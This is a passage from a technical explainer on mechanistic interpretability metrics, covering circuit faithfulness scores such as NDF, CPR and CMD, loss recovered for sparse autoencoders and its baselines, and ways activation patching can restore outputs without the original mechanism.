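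The main result of *Query Circuits* is an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 percent of the model. For each question, the method derived one circuit from the original wording and one from each of nine paraphrases, then kept the one with the highest NDF on the original question. Choosing the best of ten raises the score even if the circuits differ only by chance, but chance does not explain most of this result. On the astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits had an NDF near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

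The researchers also tested whether a higher NDF identifies more useful circuits. For each of 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten circuits and set the gender-related sparse autoencoder features in each to zero. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits with the highest-scoring circuits and 0.23 with the lowest-scoring ones. NDF is therefore somewhat informative about which circuits are useful for changing the model. The experiment did not compare NDF with the unclipped score, so it doesn't show which is better at identifying useful circuits.

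### The benchmark's two summary scores

A circuit's score also depends on how many edges the researcher chose to keep. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods for finding circuits across several models and tasks. They score circuits of many sizes for each method and combine the results. Their faithfulness metric, f, is the recovery score with logit difference as the output measure and the empty circuit as the baseline.

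They argue that researchers have used the word faithfulness for two different goals. One is to find the components that help the model do a task, and the other is to find every component that affects its behaviour, including those that make it worse. They give each goal its own score. If C_k is the circuit that contains a fraction k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, for k from 0 to 1

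CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of scores against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 100 percent, and 0 is best. The benchmark approximates both areas by testing ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and connecting the scores with straight lines. NDF takes a single circuit's distance from 100 percent, |1 − f|, caps it at 1, and subtracts it from 1.

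The additive example shows how the two scores differ. Suppose that two methods both find A first, but one adds B next and the other adds S. Treating the three components as equal shares of the model gives these values:

| Order of adding components | Scores with 0, 1, 2 and 3 components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, S | 0, 100, 143, 100% | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| A, S, B | 0, 100, 57, 100% | 0.69 | 0.31 |

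CPR is higher for the method that leaves the suppressor until last, because the overshoot adds area under the curve. CMD is the same for both methods. A researcher who wants to know what helps the model choose "Mary" would prefer the method with the higher CPR. Neither order is better for explaining the full computation, since both omit an important component at the second step.

Testing several sizes also makes the cancellation visible. A alone scores 100 percent, but adding either of the other components moves the score away from 100 percent, which would not happen if they had no effect. A single score lacks this evidence, and so does a one-number summary of the curve, because a CMD of 0.31 could come from an overshoot, a shortfall or slow recovery.

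*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares its method with earlier ones on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks and reports CMD averaged over three random seeds. These values rank the methods by closeness to the model but do not show which methods overshoot.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding circuits that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, including cases where the behaviour is undesirable.

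*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD does not serve its purpose, because a method that correctly identifies a suppressive component gives it a large absolute score and includes it in the circuit early, which lowers f and raises CMD. The paper therefore reports CMD only in its appendix.

The objection holds for circuits that are still below 100 percent, where adding a suppressor moves the score further from the model's. In a circuit that already overshoots, adding the suppressor lowers CMD. The objection applies more strongly to CPR, which falls whenever a method adds a suppressor, whatever the current score. This matters less because CPR is meant to find helpful components, and a method can rank them by signed effect.

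One reference point for CMD is a method that recovers nothing until it has included every edge. It scores 0 at half the edges and 100 percent at all of them, and the straight line between these points makes its CMD about 0.75. The random circuits of Mueller and colleagues have CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, so they behave almost like this method. Information flow routes, which selects edges by the similarity between vectors and makes no interventions, does worse, with a CMD of 0.83 on IOI in Llama 3.1. If its largest circuit is the full model, a CMD this high is possible only if a smaller circuit scored below 0 or above 200 percent, and CMD does not show which.

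The integral also gives little weight to small circuits. Half of its range covers circuits with more than half of the model's edges, which are too large to be useful explanations. A method that recovers nothing with 5 percent of the edges and everything from 10 percent onwards has a CMD of about 0.07, so it looks almost as good as one that recovers everything with 0.1 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80 percent of performance with 1 percent of the components more impressive than recovering 90 percent with 10 percent, and a full curve lets readers make that comparison.

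Mueller and colleagues do not bound CPR or CMD, because they cannot predict the best and worst possible values in a real network and bounding would discard information. They also test the methods on a small model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, where they can check the selected edges directly. Patching every edge exactly gave the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. But on the small model, it ranked the edges worse than random scores did, with an area under the curve of 0.28 compared with 0.44.

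The two results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it runs so slowly that they had to use fewer examples. They also note that it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Even so, the contrast shows that a good CMD on one model does not guarantee that a method finds the right edges on another.

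### Searches that stop at 100 percent

Some searches treat a circuit as complete when it scores close to 100 percent. In their work on arithmetic errors, Bertolazzi and colleagues ranked edges by the absolute size of their estimated effect, then grew a circuit from 100 edges in steps of 20 until it scored 99 to 101 percent. The final circuits had 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1 percent of each model.

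A window with an upper limit is stricter than a threshold such as 85 percent because it also rejects circuits that score too high. In the additive example, a search that starts with A and B scores 143 percent and has to continue until it includes S, the third component. But a search that starts with one component finds A, scores 100 percent and stops, so the result depends on the starting size.

A search that ends at 900 edges has tested 41 circuits, and if the score rises and falls as edges are added, each test is another chance for it to land in the window by cancellation. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompt pairs to test circuits and to decide when to stop the search, so the circuit had to score near 100 percent to be chosen. Measuring how well the circuit performs would require new prompts.

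Their results show that the search does not stop at a minimal circuit. For errors in the final answer of a word problem, they found a circuit in Qwen-2.5-1.5B for each of eight templates and kept only the edges shared by all eight. These 53 edges scored almost 100 percent on average, although every search had to include at least 100. The extra edges in the eight circuits therefore had a combined effect of about zero on average, either because they did nothing or because their effects cancelled.

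Some of the 53 edges mattered more than others. Keeping only the 49 that also belonged to the circuit for another type of error lowered the score by roughly 17 points, to about 83 percent. Agreement between templates is better evidence for the shared edges than the stopping rule is, because an edge that entered one circuit by coincidence would be unlikely to appear in all eight.

A search can check for cancellation by continuing past its usual stopping point. The omitted edges probably matter little if the score stays near 100 percent as the circuit grows, but they matter a lot if it rises to 143 percent and then falls back. Wu and colleagues build in this check by recording the worst result among all circuits of a given size or larger. In the additive example, A would get an unfaithfulness of 0.43 instead of 0, because adding B or S moves the score 43 percentage points away from 100 percent.

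### Reporting overshoot without clipping

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report scores above 100 percent unchanged and say they indicate overshoot. In their sycophancy experiments, they tried to reconstruct how far the model's activation at layer 15 points along a direction associated with sycophancy. The 3,000 highest-ranked edges had a recovery score F of 103.0 percent and a mirror score N of 87.3 percent. A circuit of 16,451 edges, all connected by paths from the input to layer 15, had an F of 101.3 percent and an N of 87.4 percent.

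Publishing both numbers lets readers investigate where the overshoot came from. If the effects were purely additive, N would also be 103 percent, but it is much lower. The edges outside the 3,000-edge circuit recover 12.7 percent of the gap by themselves, but adding them to the circuit lowers the score by 3 points. Their effect therefore changes sign depending on whether the circuit is working, so it is not a fixed suppressive contribution.

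Backup components are one possible explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that normally contribute little to a task but take over part of it when other heads fail. Edges that behave this way could recover some of the signal without the circuit and add nothing useful when the circuit is intact. The two scores do not distinguish backup behavior from other interactions. Clipping F to 100 percent, however, would have removed the evidence that the outside edges also slightly oppose the circuit.

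The same researchers count a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85 percent of the gap, with no upper limit. An overshoot of 1 or 3 points doesn't change that judgement, but a circuit that scored 143 percent would also pass. Requiring a score between 85 and 115 percent, equivalent to an NDF of at least 0.85, would treat overshoot and undershoot alike. Readers would still need the clean, baseline and patched values to tell a true overshoot from a negative gap.

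## Scoring sparse autoencoders by loss recovered

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Its encoder converts the activation x into a list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the active features to rebuild an approximation of x. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

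f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training determines the matrices W and the constant vectors b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total feature strength, which keeps most features inactive.

The rebuilt activation always differs somewhat from the original. The squared distance between them measures the size of the error but not how much the error affects the model's predictions. Loss recovered measures that effect.

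### Three runs of the model

The researcher runs the model three times on the same text and records its average cross-entropy loss each time:

1. In the original run, nothing changes. Call the loss L_orig.
2. In the spliced run, the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations at one place in the model, and all later parts compute from them. Call the loss L_SAE.
3. In the zero-ablated run, zeros replace the same activations. Call the loss L_zero.

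The Gated SAE paper defines loss recovered as

1 − (L_SAE − L_orig) / (L_zero − L_orig)

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, use

(L_SAE − L_zero) / (L_orig − L_zero)

Putting the first expression over a common denominator gives (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_orig), and multiplying top and bottom by −1 gives the second. Both expressions equal the recovery score R with c = L_orig, b = L_zero and y = L_SAE. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0 percent, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100 percent.

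Loss recovered is a ratio of averages, so tokens with tiny gaps cannot distort it, but it does not show how the added loss is distributed across tokens. An average added loss of 0.2 could mean 0.2 on every token, or 2.0 on one token in ten and none on the rest.

Redwood Research's 2022 causal scrubbing posts used the same kind of ratio but set the 0 percent point differently. In the induction-head experiment described earlier, the baseline run used activations the model produces on another text, so the gap in loss was only 0.053. With that gap, a 0.005 increase in loss lowers the score by about 10 percentage points. With a gap of 11, which is plausible for an SAE with a zero baseline, the same increase lowers it by about 0.05 points. "90 percent of the loss recovered" therefore corresponds to very different increases in loss in the causal scrubbing and SAE literatures.

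### A worked example

Suppose the loss is 2 in the original run, 3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 13 when zeros replace them. The SAE recovers (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91 percent, of the loss.

The raw losses are less impressive than the score. Loss here is measured in nats, since the formula uses natural logarithms, so a loss of L means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the right tokens is e^−L. This mean is 13.5 percent in the original run, 5 percent with the SAE and about two in a million with zeros in place of the activations. The zeroed model in the example does worse than a model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which would have a loss of only 10.8, and this difference raises the SAE's score.

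Now suppose mean ablation gives a loss of 6. With this baseline, the same SAE recovers (6 − 3) / (6 − 2), or 75 percent. The unrecovered share has grown from 9 to 25 percent, although the SAE, the model and the added loss of 1 nat are unchanged.

The choice of baseline matters more because the decoder has a constant vector, b_dec, which it outputs when no feature is active. Suppose an SAE has learned the average activation as its b_dec and nothing else. Splicing it in is the same as mean ablation, so its loss is 6. With a zero baseline, it recovers (13 − 6) / (13 − 2), or 64 percent, without using any features. Only 27 of the other SAE's 91 points then come from its features. With a mean baseline, the SAE without features scores 0.

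Researchers already use the mean as the reference for reconstruction error. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) divide an SAE's mean squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation. An SAE that learned only the average would score 1, no better than this baseline.

### Why the place in the model matters

Replacing the whole residual stream with zeros at every position gives the later layers the same input for every text, so the model's prediction no longer depends on the text. A good fixed prediction would follow the overall frequencies of words, but the later layers never learned to produce one from zeros.

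Mean ablation also deletes all information about the text, but it keeps the constant offset that later layers normally receive, so the loss in the example is 6 instead of 13.

Attention and MLP outputs are single terms in the sum that makes up the stream. Zeroing one of them leaves the token codes and every other layer's contribution in place, so the model can usually still make reasonable predictions. The gap is therefore much smaller. The following invented losses show what this does to the score:

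| Place of the SAE | L_orig | L_zero | L_SAE | Added loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 2.00 | 13.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 91% |
| One layer's MLP output | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 75% |

The MLP SAE increases the loss by a twentieth as much as the residual-stream SAE, but its loss-recovered score is lower. This is mainly because models depend more on their residual stream than on any one MLP, so comparing the percentages would wrongly suggest that SAEs work better on the residual stream.

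Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. Their new design, the Gated SAE, uses separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strong it is. At every place they tested, it did at least as well as standard SAEs that had 50 percent more features to equalize training compute.

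SAEs at the same place in the same model share a baseline, so replacing the zero baseline with another would not change their order by loss recovered. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports that, over the usual range of sparsity, Gated SAEs need half as many active features for comparable reconstruction. This claim does not depend on the baseline either, because equal loss recovered at one place means equal loss. But a statement that an SAE recovers 98 percent of the loss does depend on the baseline.

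### OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues give the best-known example of a high score that makes an SAE look better than it is. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's residual stream activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss with the zero baseline.

When they spliced the reconstructions into GPT-4, however, the language modelling loss matched that of a model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They argue that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even an SAE that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score well. They therefore report the 98.2 percent score in a footnote and the compute comparison in the main text.

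An SAE can have a high loss recovered and a low equivalent compute because each further reduction in loss takes more training compute. To find the equivalent compute, a researcher compares the spliced loss with the losses of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. Suppose, using invented figures, that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.06 nats near GPT-4's level and that zeroing the stream raises the loss by 11 nats. A tenfold cut in compute undoes 3.3 doublings and adds 0.2 nats, which is 1.8 percent of 11. An SAE that added 0.2 nats would therefore recover 98.2 percent of the loss, even though the spliced model would only match one trained with a tenth of the compute.

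The 10 percent figure can also make the SAE look worse than it is. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still have been a strong language model, so the figure does not mean that the SAE loses 90 percent of GPT-4's abilities. The figure also compares only average losses, and GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in may make different mistakes from a smaller model with the same loss. The result dates from 2024 and concerns one SAE, so it is better evidence about the zero baseline than about what SAEs can achieve now.

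### Other ways to report the damage

Researchers have at least four alternatives to the zero baseline:

| Measure | Value in the worked example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered from mean ablation | 75% | No credit for learning the average activation | Still depends on how much the model needs that activation |
| Added loss | 1 nat | Needs no baseline | Hard to judge without knowing the model |
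| KL divergence from the original model | Not determined by the losses | Detects changed predictions even if the average loss is the same | Needs both full sets of probabilities |
| Equivalent training compute | Not determined by the losses | Relates the damage to something familiar | Needs a series of trained models |

Added loss and KL divergence are closely related. At one position in a text, let q(i) be the true probability that token i comes next, P(i) the original model's probability and Q(i) the probability with the SAE spliced in. Over many texts, the expected added loss is

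Σ_i q(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The KL divergence is the same sum weighted by P(i) instead of q(i). The two are equal if the original model predicts perfectly (P = q), but otherwise they can differ. For example, an SAE could correct some of the model's mistakes and introduce others of the same size, leaving the added loss at zero. The KL divergence would still be positive, because the spliced model's predictions differ from the original's. Gao and colleagues report both measures.

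Added loss measures how much worse the model predicts text with the SAE spliced in, while KL divergence measures how much the SAE changes the model's predictions. An SAE is usually meant to explain the model, including its mistakes, so KL divergence is usually the better match. Like added loss, it has no natural scale, so readers need a reference to judge whether 0.2 nats is large.

Added loss takes less compute than loss recovered because it needs no ablated run. Mean ablation requires an average over a dataset, which researchers often already have from training the SAE. KL divergence needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary from two runs, but no further runs. Equivalent compute requires by far the most resources because it needs a series of models that share the studied model's design and training setup. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, but few outside groups have anything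 comparable for the models they study.

The other argument for the zero baseline is that earlier papers use it, so a paper that reported only a mean-ablation score could not be compared directly with their results. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE paper took loss recovered from a 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues, along with L0, the average number of active features per token. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda co-wrote both that paper and SAEBench, which used the same definition a year later.

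The old score is worth reporting for continuity, but not on its own. A paper that publishes L_orig, L_SAE and L_zero lets readers compute both that score and the added loss. If it also publishes the mean-ablated loss, they can compute the score with a mean baseline. Measuring these losses takes seconds or minutes, while training a large SAE takes hours.

### Errors of equal size can do unequal damage

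Loss recovered is useful because the size of the reconstruction error does not determine its effect on the model. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's output more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original.

Part of the explanation may be that an activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and later layers may barely respond to most of them. A random error spreads over all of these dimensions. An SAE's error is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it can be concentrated in directions that later layers use. If so, the SAE misses something that matters to the model, and this can happen even when the squared error is small.

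Training can also produce errors that all point the same way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe shrinkage, which comes from the penalty on feature strength. Take an SAE with a single feature and an activation of exactly 1. It could reconstruct the activation perfectly with f = 1, but with a penalty weight of 1, training minimizes

(1 − f)² + f

The derivative is −2(1 − f) + 1, which is zero at f = 1/2, so the SAE rebuilds half of the activation. In a larger SAE, the penalty makes every active feature too weak, whereas random errors would make some too weak and others too strong.

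Gao and colleagues provide further evidence that the size of the error alone does not determine the added loss. Their TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k strongest features. On GPT-2 small, with 128 active features per token, a TopK SAE gave a lower spliced loss than SAEs with other activation functions at the same squared error. Within one type of SAE and at a fixed number of active features, squared error and added loss followed a clean power law as the dictionary grew. This relation could break down when they changed k after training.

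Squared error is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing SAEs of similar design, but a poor one across different designs. Loss recovered can tell different designs apart, provided that the SAEs sit at the same place in the same model, but it cannot show that an SAE's features are meaningful. Both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would recover 100 percent of the loss by assigning a separate feature to each activation, without explaining anything.

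### The zero baseline in 2025 and 2026

Despite Gao and colleagues' criticism, SAEBench uses the zero baseline to score more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It calls the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, and its results support this. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of different sizes at once, did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction but substantially better at separating independent concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. A researcher who chose by loss recovered would therefore have rejected the SAE that was best at separating concepts.

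Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) also use the SAEBench score in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied how much training data an SAE needs, but their tables also show how little the score varies. The following results are for standard SAEs with about 65,000 features, trained on 500 million activations from the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs differ only in how strongly training penalized active features.

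| Active features per token | Loss recovered | Unrecovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,924 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 1,332 | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 804 | 0.992 | 0.8% |
| 378 | 0.988 | 1.2% |
| 220 | 0.987 | 1.3% |
| 107 | 0.979 | 2.1% |

The number of active features falls by a factor of 18, while the score falls by less than 2 percentage points. All six SAEs have excellent scores, even the one that uses 1,924 features per token and so hardly simplifies Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions. The unrecovered share is more informative, because it rises sevenfold from the first row to the last.

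The gap behind these percentages can be estimated from the scores. The Gemma scores in the tables, such as 0.997, 0.995, 0.993, 0.992 and 0.990, are spaced in steps of about 0.0016, probably because of rounding. The researchers ran Gemma in bfloat16, a number format that can represent values between 2 and 4 only in steps of 1/64, and the model's loss on ordinary text probably lies in that range. If a step of 1/64 in the loss produces a step of 0.0016 in the score, the gap is about 9.5 nats. On that estimate, the SAE with 107 active features adds about 0.2 nats to the loss and the one with 1,924 adds about 0.03.

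On this estimate, two SAEs whose scores differ by 0.002 may be a single rounding step apart. For SAEs with about 16,000 features, roughly 80 of them active, the scores at 500 million activations were 0.987 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, 0.985 for Matryoshka and 0.964 for the standard SAE. The standard SAE is clearly behind, but the differences among the other three are too small to rank them.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that SAEs with nearly the same loss recovered can have very different features. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 16,000 features on 5 million activations and compared them with the SAEs trained on 500 million. Using less data lowered loss recovered only from 0.987 to 0.979 with 80 active features, and from 0.992 to 0.985 with 160. But when they paired the features of the small-data and large-data SAEs by the similarity of their directions, only 2.2 percent had a close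 match, meaning that the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. With 50 million activations, 28.9 percent had one.

The cosine threshold is strict, and for two-thirds of the features in the small-data SAE, the encoder and decoder at least matched the same partner. Even so, the fact that two SAEs recover 98 percent of the loss gives almost no support for claims about individual features.

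The choice of training data can move loss recovered and interpretability in opposite directions. Ghosh and colleagues selected 5 million activations either at random or to be as different from each other as possible. In a BatchTopK SAE with 65,000 features, the diverse data lowered loss recovered from 0.980 to 0.954. It raised the automated interpretability score, which tests whether a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active, from 0.785 to 0.848. The number of active features also fell from 80 to 53, so the change in data may not be the only cause. But across all matched comparisons, the diverse data gave the higher interpretability score 79 percent of the time.

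Another paper from 2026 adds a further layer of division. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, tests SAEs in which each feature direction has only a few nonzero entries, which saves storage. The most compressed version, on Qwen2.5-3B, stores 293 times fewer decoder values than a normal SAE and retains 84 percent of the normal SAE's loss recovered. This is one recovery score divided by another. Let L_comp be the loss with the compressed SAE and L_dense the loss with the normal one. The ratio is

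[(L_zero − L_comp) / (L_zero − L_orig)] / [(L_zero − L_dense) / (L_zero − L_orig)] = (L_zero − L_comp) / (L_zero − L_dense)

The original model's loss cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio does not show how far either SAE's loss is from the original model's. If the normal SAE recovered 98 percent, the compressed one would recover 82 percent, and the unrecovered share would be about nine times as large. "Retains 84 percent" is correct but makes the difference seem much smaller.

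### What the 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks covers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an ICML 2026 paper, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench metrics and advised researchers to stop using two of them. Loss recovered was not among the six, which are meant to measure feature quality, for example by testing whether a few features are enough to classify a text by topic. Chanin used reconstruction measures mainly as a reference and recommended reporting them by default. These measures are squared error, explained variance, KL divergence and a cross-entropy measure that Chanin calls CE preservation.

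CE preservation is probably SAEBench's loss recovered or something close to it. The distinction doesn't matter for most of Chanin's tests, because the SAEs being compared all come from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. If the evaluation text is also the same, loss recovered is just the spliced loss rescaled, so both give the same ranking of SAEs and the same signal-to-noise ratio.

Chanin trained four clearly different SAEs and saved many checkpoints of each during training. For every metric, he divided the variation between the four SAEs by the variation between neighbouring checkpoints of the same SAE. A ratio of 1 means that real differences are no larger than the noise, and Chanin regards 2 or more as comfortable. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error and explained variance, 10.4 for KL divergence and 8.4 for the cross-entropy measure. It was between 5.4 and 6.6 for the best of the six audited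 metrics, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets.

The cross-entropy measure did less well when the SAEs were similar. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each with three random seeds, and calculated what share of the variation in each metric came from the setting. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials, so he took a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a real difference. The share was 0.39 for squared error, 0.16 for cross-entropy and 0.12 for KL divergence, and he counts the last two as weak evidence. The remaining variation came from the random seed and from when in training he took the measurement.

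This suggests that a small lead in loss recovered over a similar SAE may not hold after retraining with another seed. Ghosh and colleagues' rounding steps suggest the same. Researchers comparing variants of one design should train each several times and check that the lead is larger than the spread across seeds.

One of Chanin's control experiments shows why reconstruction measures are still needed. He shuffled the rows of a working SAE's decoder, so that each feature contributed some other feature's direction to the reconstruction. Both versions of sparse probing and automated interpretability gave the damaged SAE practically the same scores as the intact one, because they depend only on when features are active. Loss recovered depends on the decoder's output, so it should fall sharply, though Chanin did not report it for this control.

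The audit does not test the zero baseline, and its methods could not have revealed a problem with it, because changing the baseline would rescale all the scores at one place in a model in the same way. Chanin's results support using the cross-entropy measure to compare quite different SAEs at the same place, but they do not support the conclusion that an SAE scoring 98 percent captures nearly everything the model does.

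## Patches that restore the output without the original mechanism

A recovery score compares the outputs of the clean, corrupted and patched runs but does not measure how the patched run produced its output. A patch can therefore score well by breaking the model, importing the results of computations done elsewhere in the network, or opening a path that the model does not use on ordinary prompts.

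### Damage that scores 50 percent

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, a patched logit difference of 0 scores 50 percent. A patch can get this score by damaging the model so badly that it assigns equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

A patch can raise the logit difference just by pushing the output towards a uniform distribution, because this lowers the probability of a likely wrong answer relative to that of the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this false positive particularly worrying because the corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability.

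Each answer's log-probability shows the damage. The table compares three invented patches that all score 50 percent. It assumes that "Mary" has a probability of 49 percent in the clean run, which puts "John" at 1.5 percent, and that the two probabilities are swapped in the corrupted run.

| Run | Log-probability of "Mary" | Log-probability of "John" | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
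| Corrupted | −4.21 | −0.71 | −3.5 | 0% |
| Patch flattens the whole output | −10.82 | −10.82 | 0 | 50% |
| Patch lowers only the logit of "John" | −3.57 | −3.57 | 0 | 50% |
| Patch makes the names share their probability equally | −1.38 | −1.38 | 0 | 50% |
| Clean | −0.71 | −4.21 | 3.5 | 100% |

The flattening patch lowers the log-probability of "Mary" by 6.6 and that of "John" by 10.1. The entire recovered logit difference of 3.5 comes from "John" falling further than "Mary". The probability of "Mary" drops from 1.5 percent to 0.002 percent.

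The other two patches raise the log-probability of "Mary". The patch that lowers only the logit of "John" raises it slightly, because the probability that "John" loses is spread across all the other tokens. That patch could still restore part of the mechanism, since the S-inhibition heads normally steer the model away from the repeated name. A drop in the wrong answer is a sign of damage only if the right answer drops too.

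Checking the right answer's probability can miss damage if the patched model still chooses from a short list of answers. For example, if a patch makes the model guess among four multiple-choice letters, the right letter's probability may rise from almost 0 to 25 percent. The researcher then has to check whether any wrong letters gained as much as the right one.

A flattened output scores 50 percent when b = −c but 0 when b = 0, so the risk depends on the baseline. Flattening can also mislead when the researcher corrupts part of a clean run. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 0, the mirror score N is 50 percent, even if the component has no role in choosing between names and corrupting it just breaks the model.

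### Late components bring clean inputs with them

In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit introduced earlier, restoring the neuron that detects both words recovers 100 percent, while restoring the head that copies "Nobel" recovers nothing. The neuron's score already includes the head's contribution, because the neuron's saved value comes from a run where everything before it was clean.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing the residual stream at the last position after the last layer has exactly the same effect on the logit difference as replacing the whole prompt, because only a fixed calculation separates the stream there from the output. The same holds for replacing the stream at every position of any one layer, if the two prompts have the same length. Both patches therefore score 100 percent regardless of what the model computes or where it computes it.

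Patching in the other direction reveals the missing parts. When Heimersheim and Nanda corrupt one part of the clean run at a time, they find that the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Changing the corrupted prompt then shows which component depends on which word. The table shows this for the toy circuit, where 1 means full recovery (R) or full loss (N).

| Corrupted prompt | Head | Embedding of "Peace" | Neuron |
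|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | R = 0, N = 1 | R = 0, N = 1 | R = 1, N = 1 |
| Random word, then "Peace" | R = 1, N = 1 | R = 0, N = 0 | R = 1, N = 1 |
| "Nobel", then random word | R = 0, N = 0 | R = 1, N = 1 | R = 1, N = 1 |

The neuron's scores are perfect in every row, so they provide no information about its inputs. The head matters only when the corruption changes "Nobel", and the embedding of "Peace" matters only when the corruption changes "Peace".

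Path patching gives more detail because it changes only what one component passes to one other component. In the corrupted run, restoring the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to recover the output. If the researcher instead starts from the clean run and corrupts everything else, the path from the head to the neuron must also stay clean. Restoring clean activations can therefore recover the output with only a cross-section of the circuit, while corrupting everything outside the circuit tests all of it.

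The researcher can also test what information a path carries, for example by taking the head's signal from another prompt that starts with "Nobel" and continues with a random word. If the model still answers "Prize", the signal only needs to carry the first word. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this is essentially causal scrubbing.

Path patching also distinguishes two structures that look the same when researchers patch whole components. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or partly cancels it.

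### AND gates, OR gates and sums

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general pattern with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. Only C connects to the output. C is an AND gate if it needs both inputs, like the neuron in the Nobel circuit, and an OR gate if either input is enough.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, in which C is the sum of its inputs. If A and B contribute equally, patching each component by itself gives these scores:

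| Gate | A or B restored in the corrupted run (R) | A or B corrupted in the clean run (N) | What a researcher misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0% | 100% | Restoring misses A and B |
| OR | 100% | 0% | Corrupting misses A and B |
| ADDER | 50% | 50% | Nothing |

C scores 100 percent in both directions for every gate. A researcher who used only one direction could therefore find C but miss the components that feed it.

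The same logic applies to whole circuits, which can have a perfect R or N while containing only one of a gate's two inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* shows that the smallest faithful circuit contains only one edge from each OR gate, and the smallest complete circuit contains only one edge from each AND gate. A circuit is complete here if it includes what a researcher must remove to stop the behaviour. A circuit with one input of an OR gate can have an R of 100 percent and an N of 0, and the scores are reversed for an AND gate.

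In real models, the backup heads described earlier act somewhat like OR gates, for example when a researcher ablates one of GPT-2 small's name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such compensation replaces about 70 percent of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference, ablating it would then lower the difference by only 0.6. With a gap of 7, the head's mirror score would be 9 percent instead of 29 percent, so the head would still show up but look much less important than it is.

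### Patching a single direction

The patches so far replace the whole output of a head, neuron or layer. Researchers also patch smaller parts, because a model may represent a feature, such as which of two names came first, as a direction in a layer's activations. Let s be the activation on the prompt that supplies the new value, t the activation on the prompt being run, and v a vector of length 1. Patching along v gives

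t + (v·s − v·t) v

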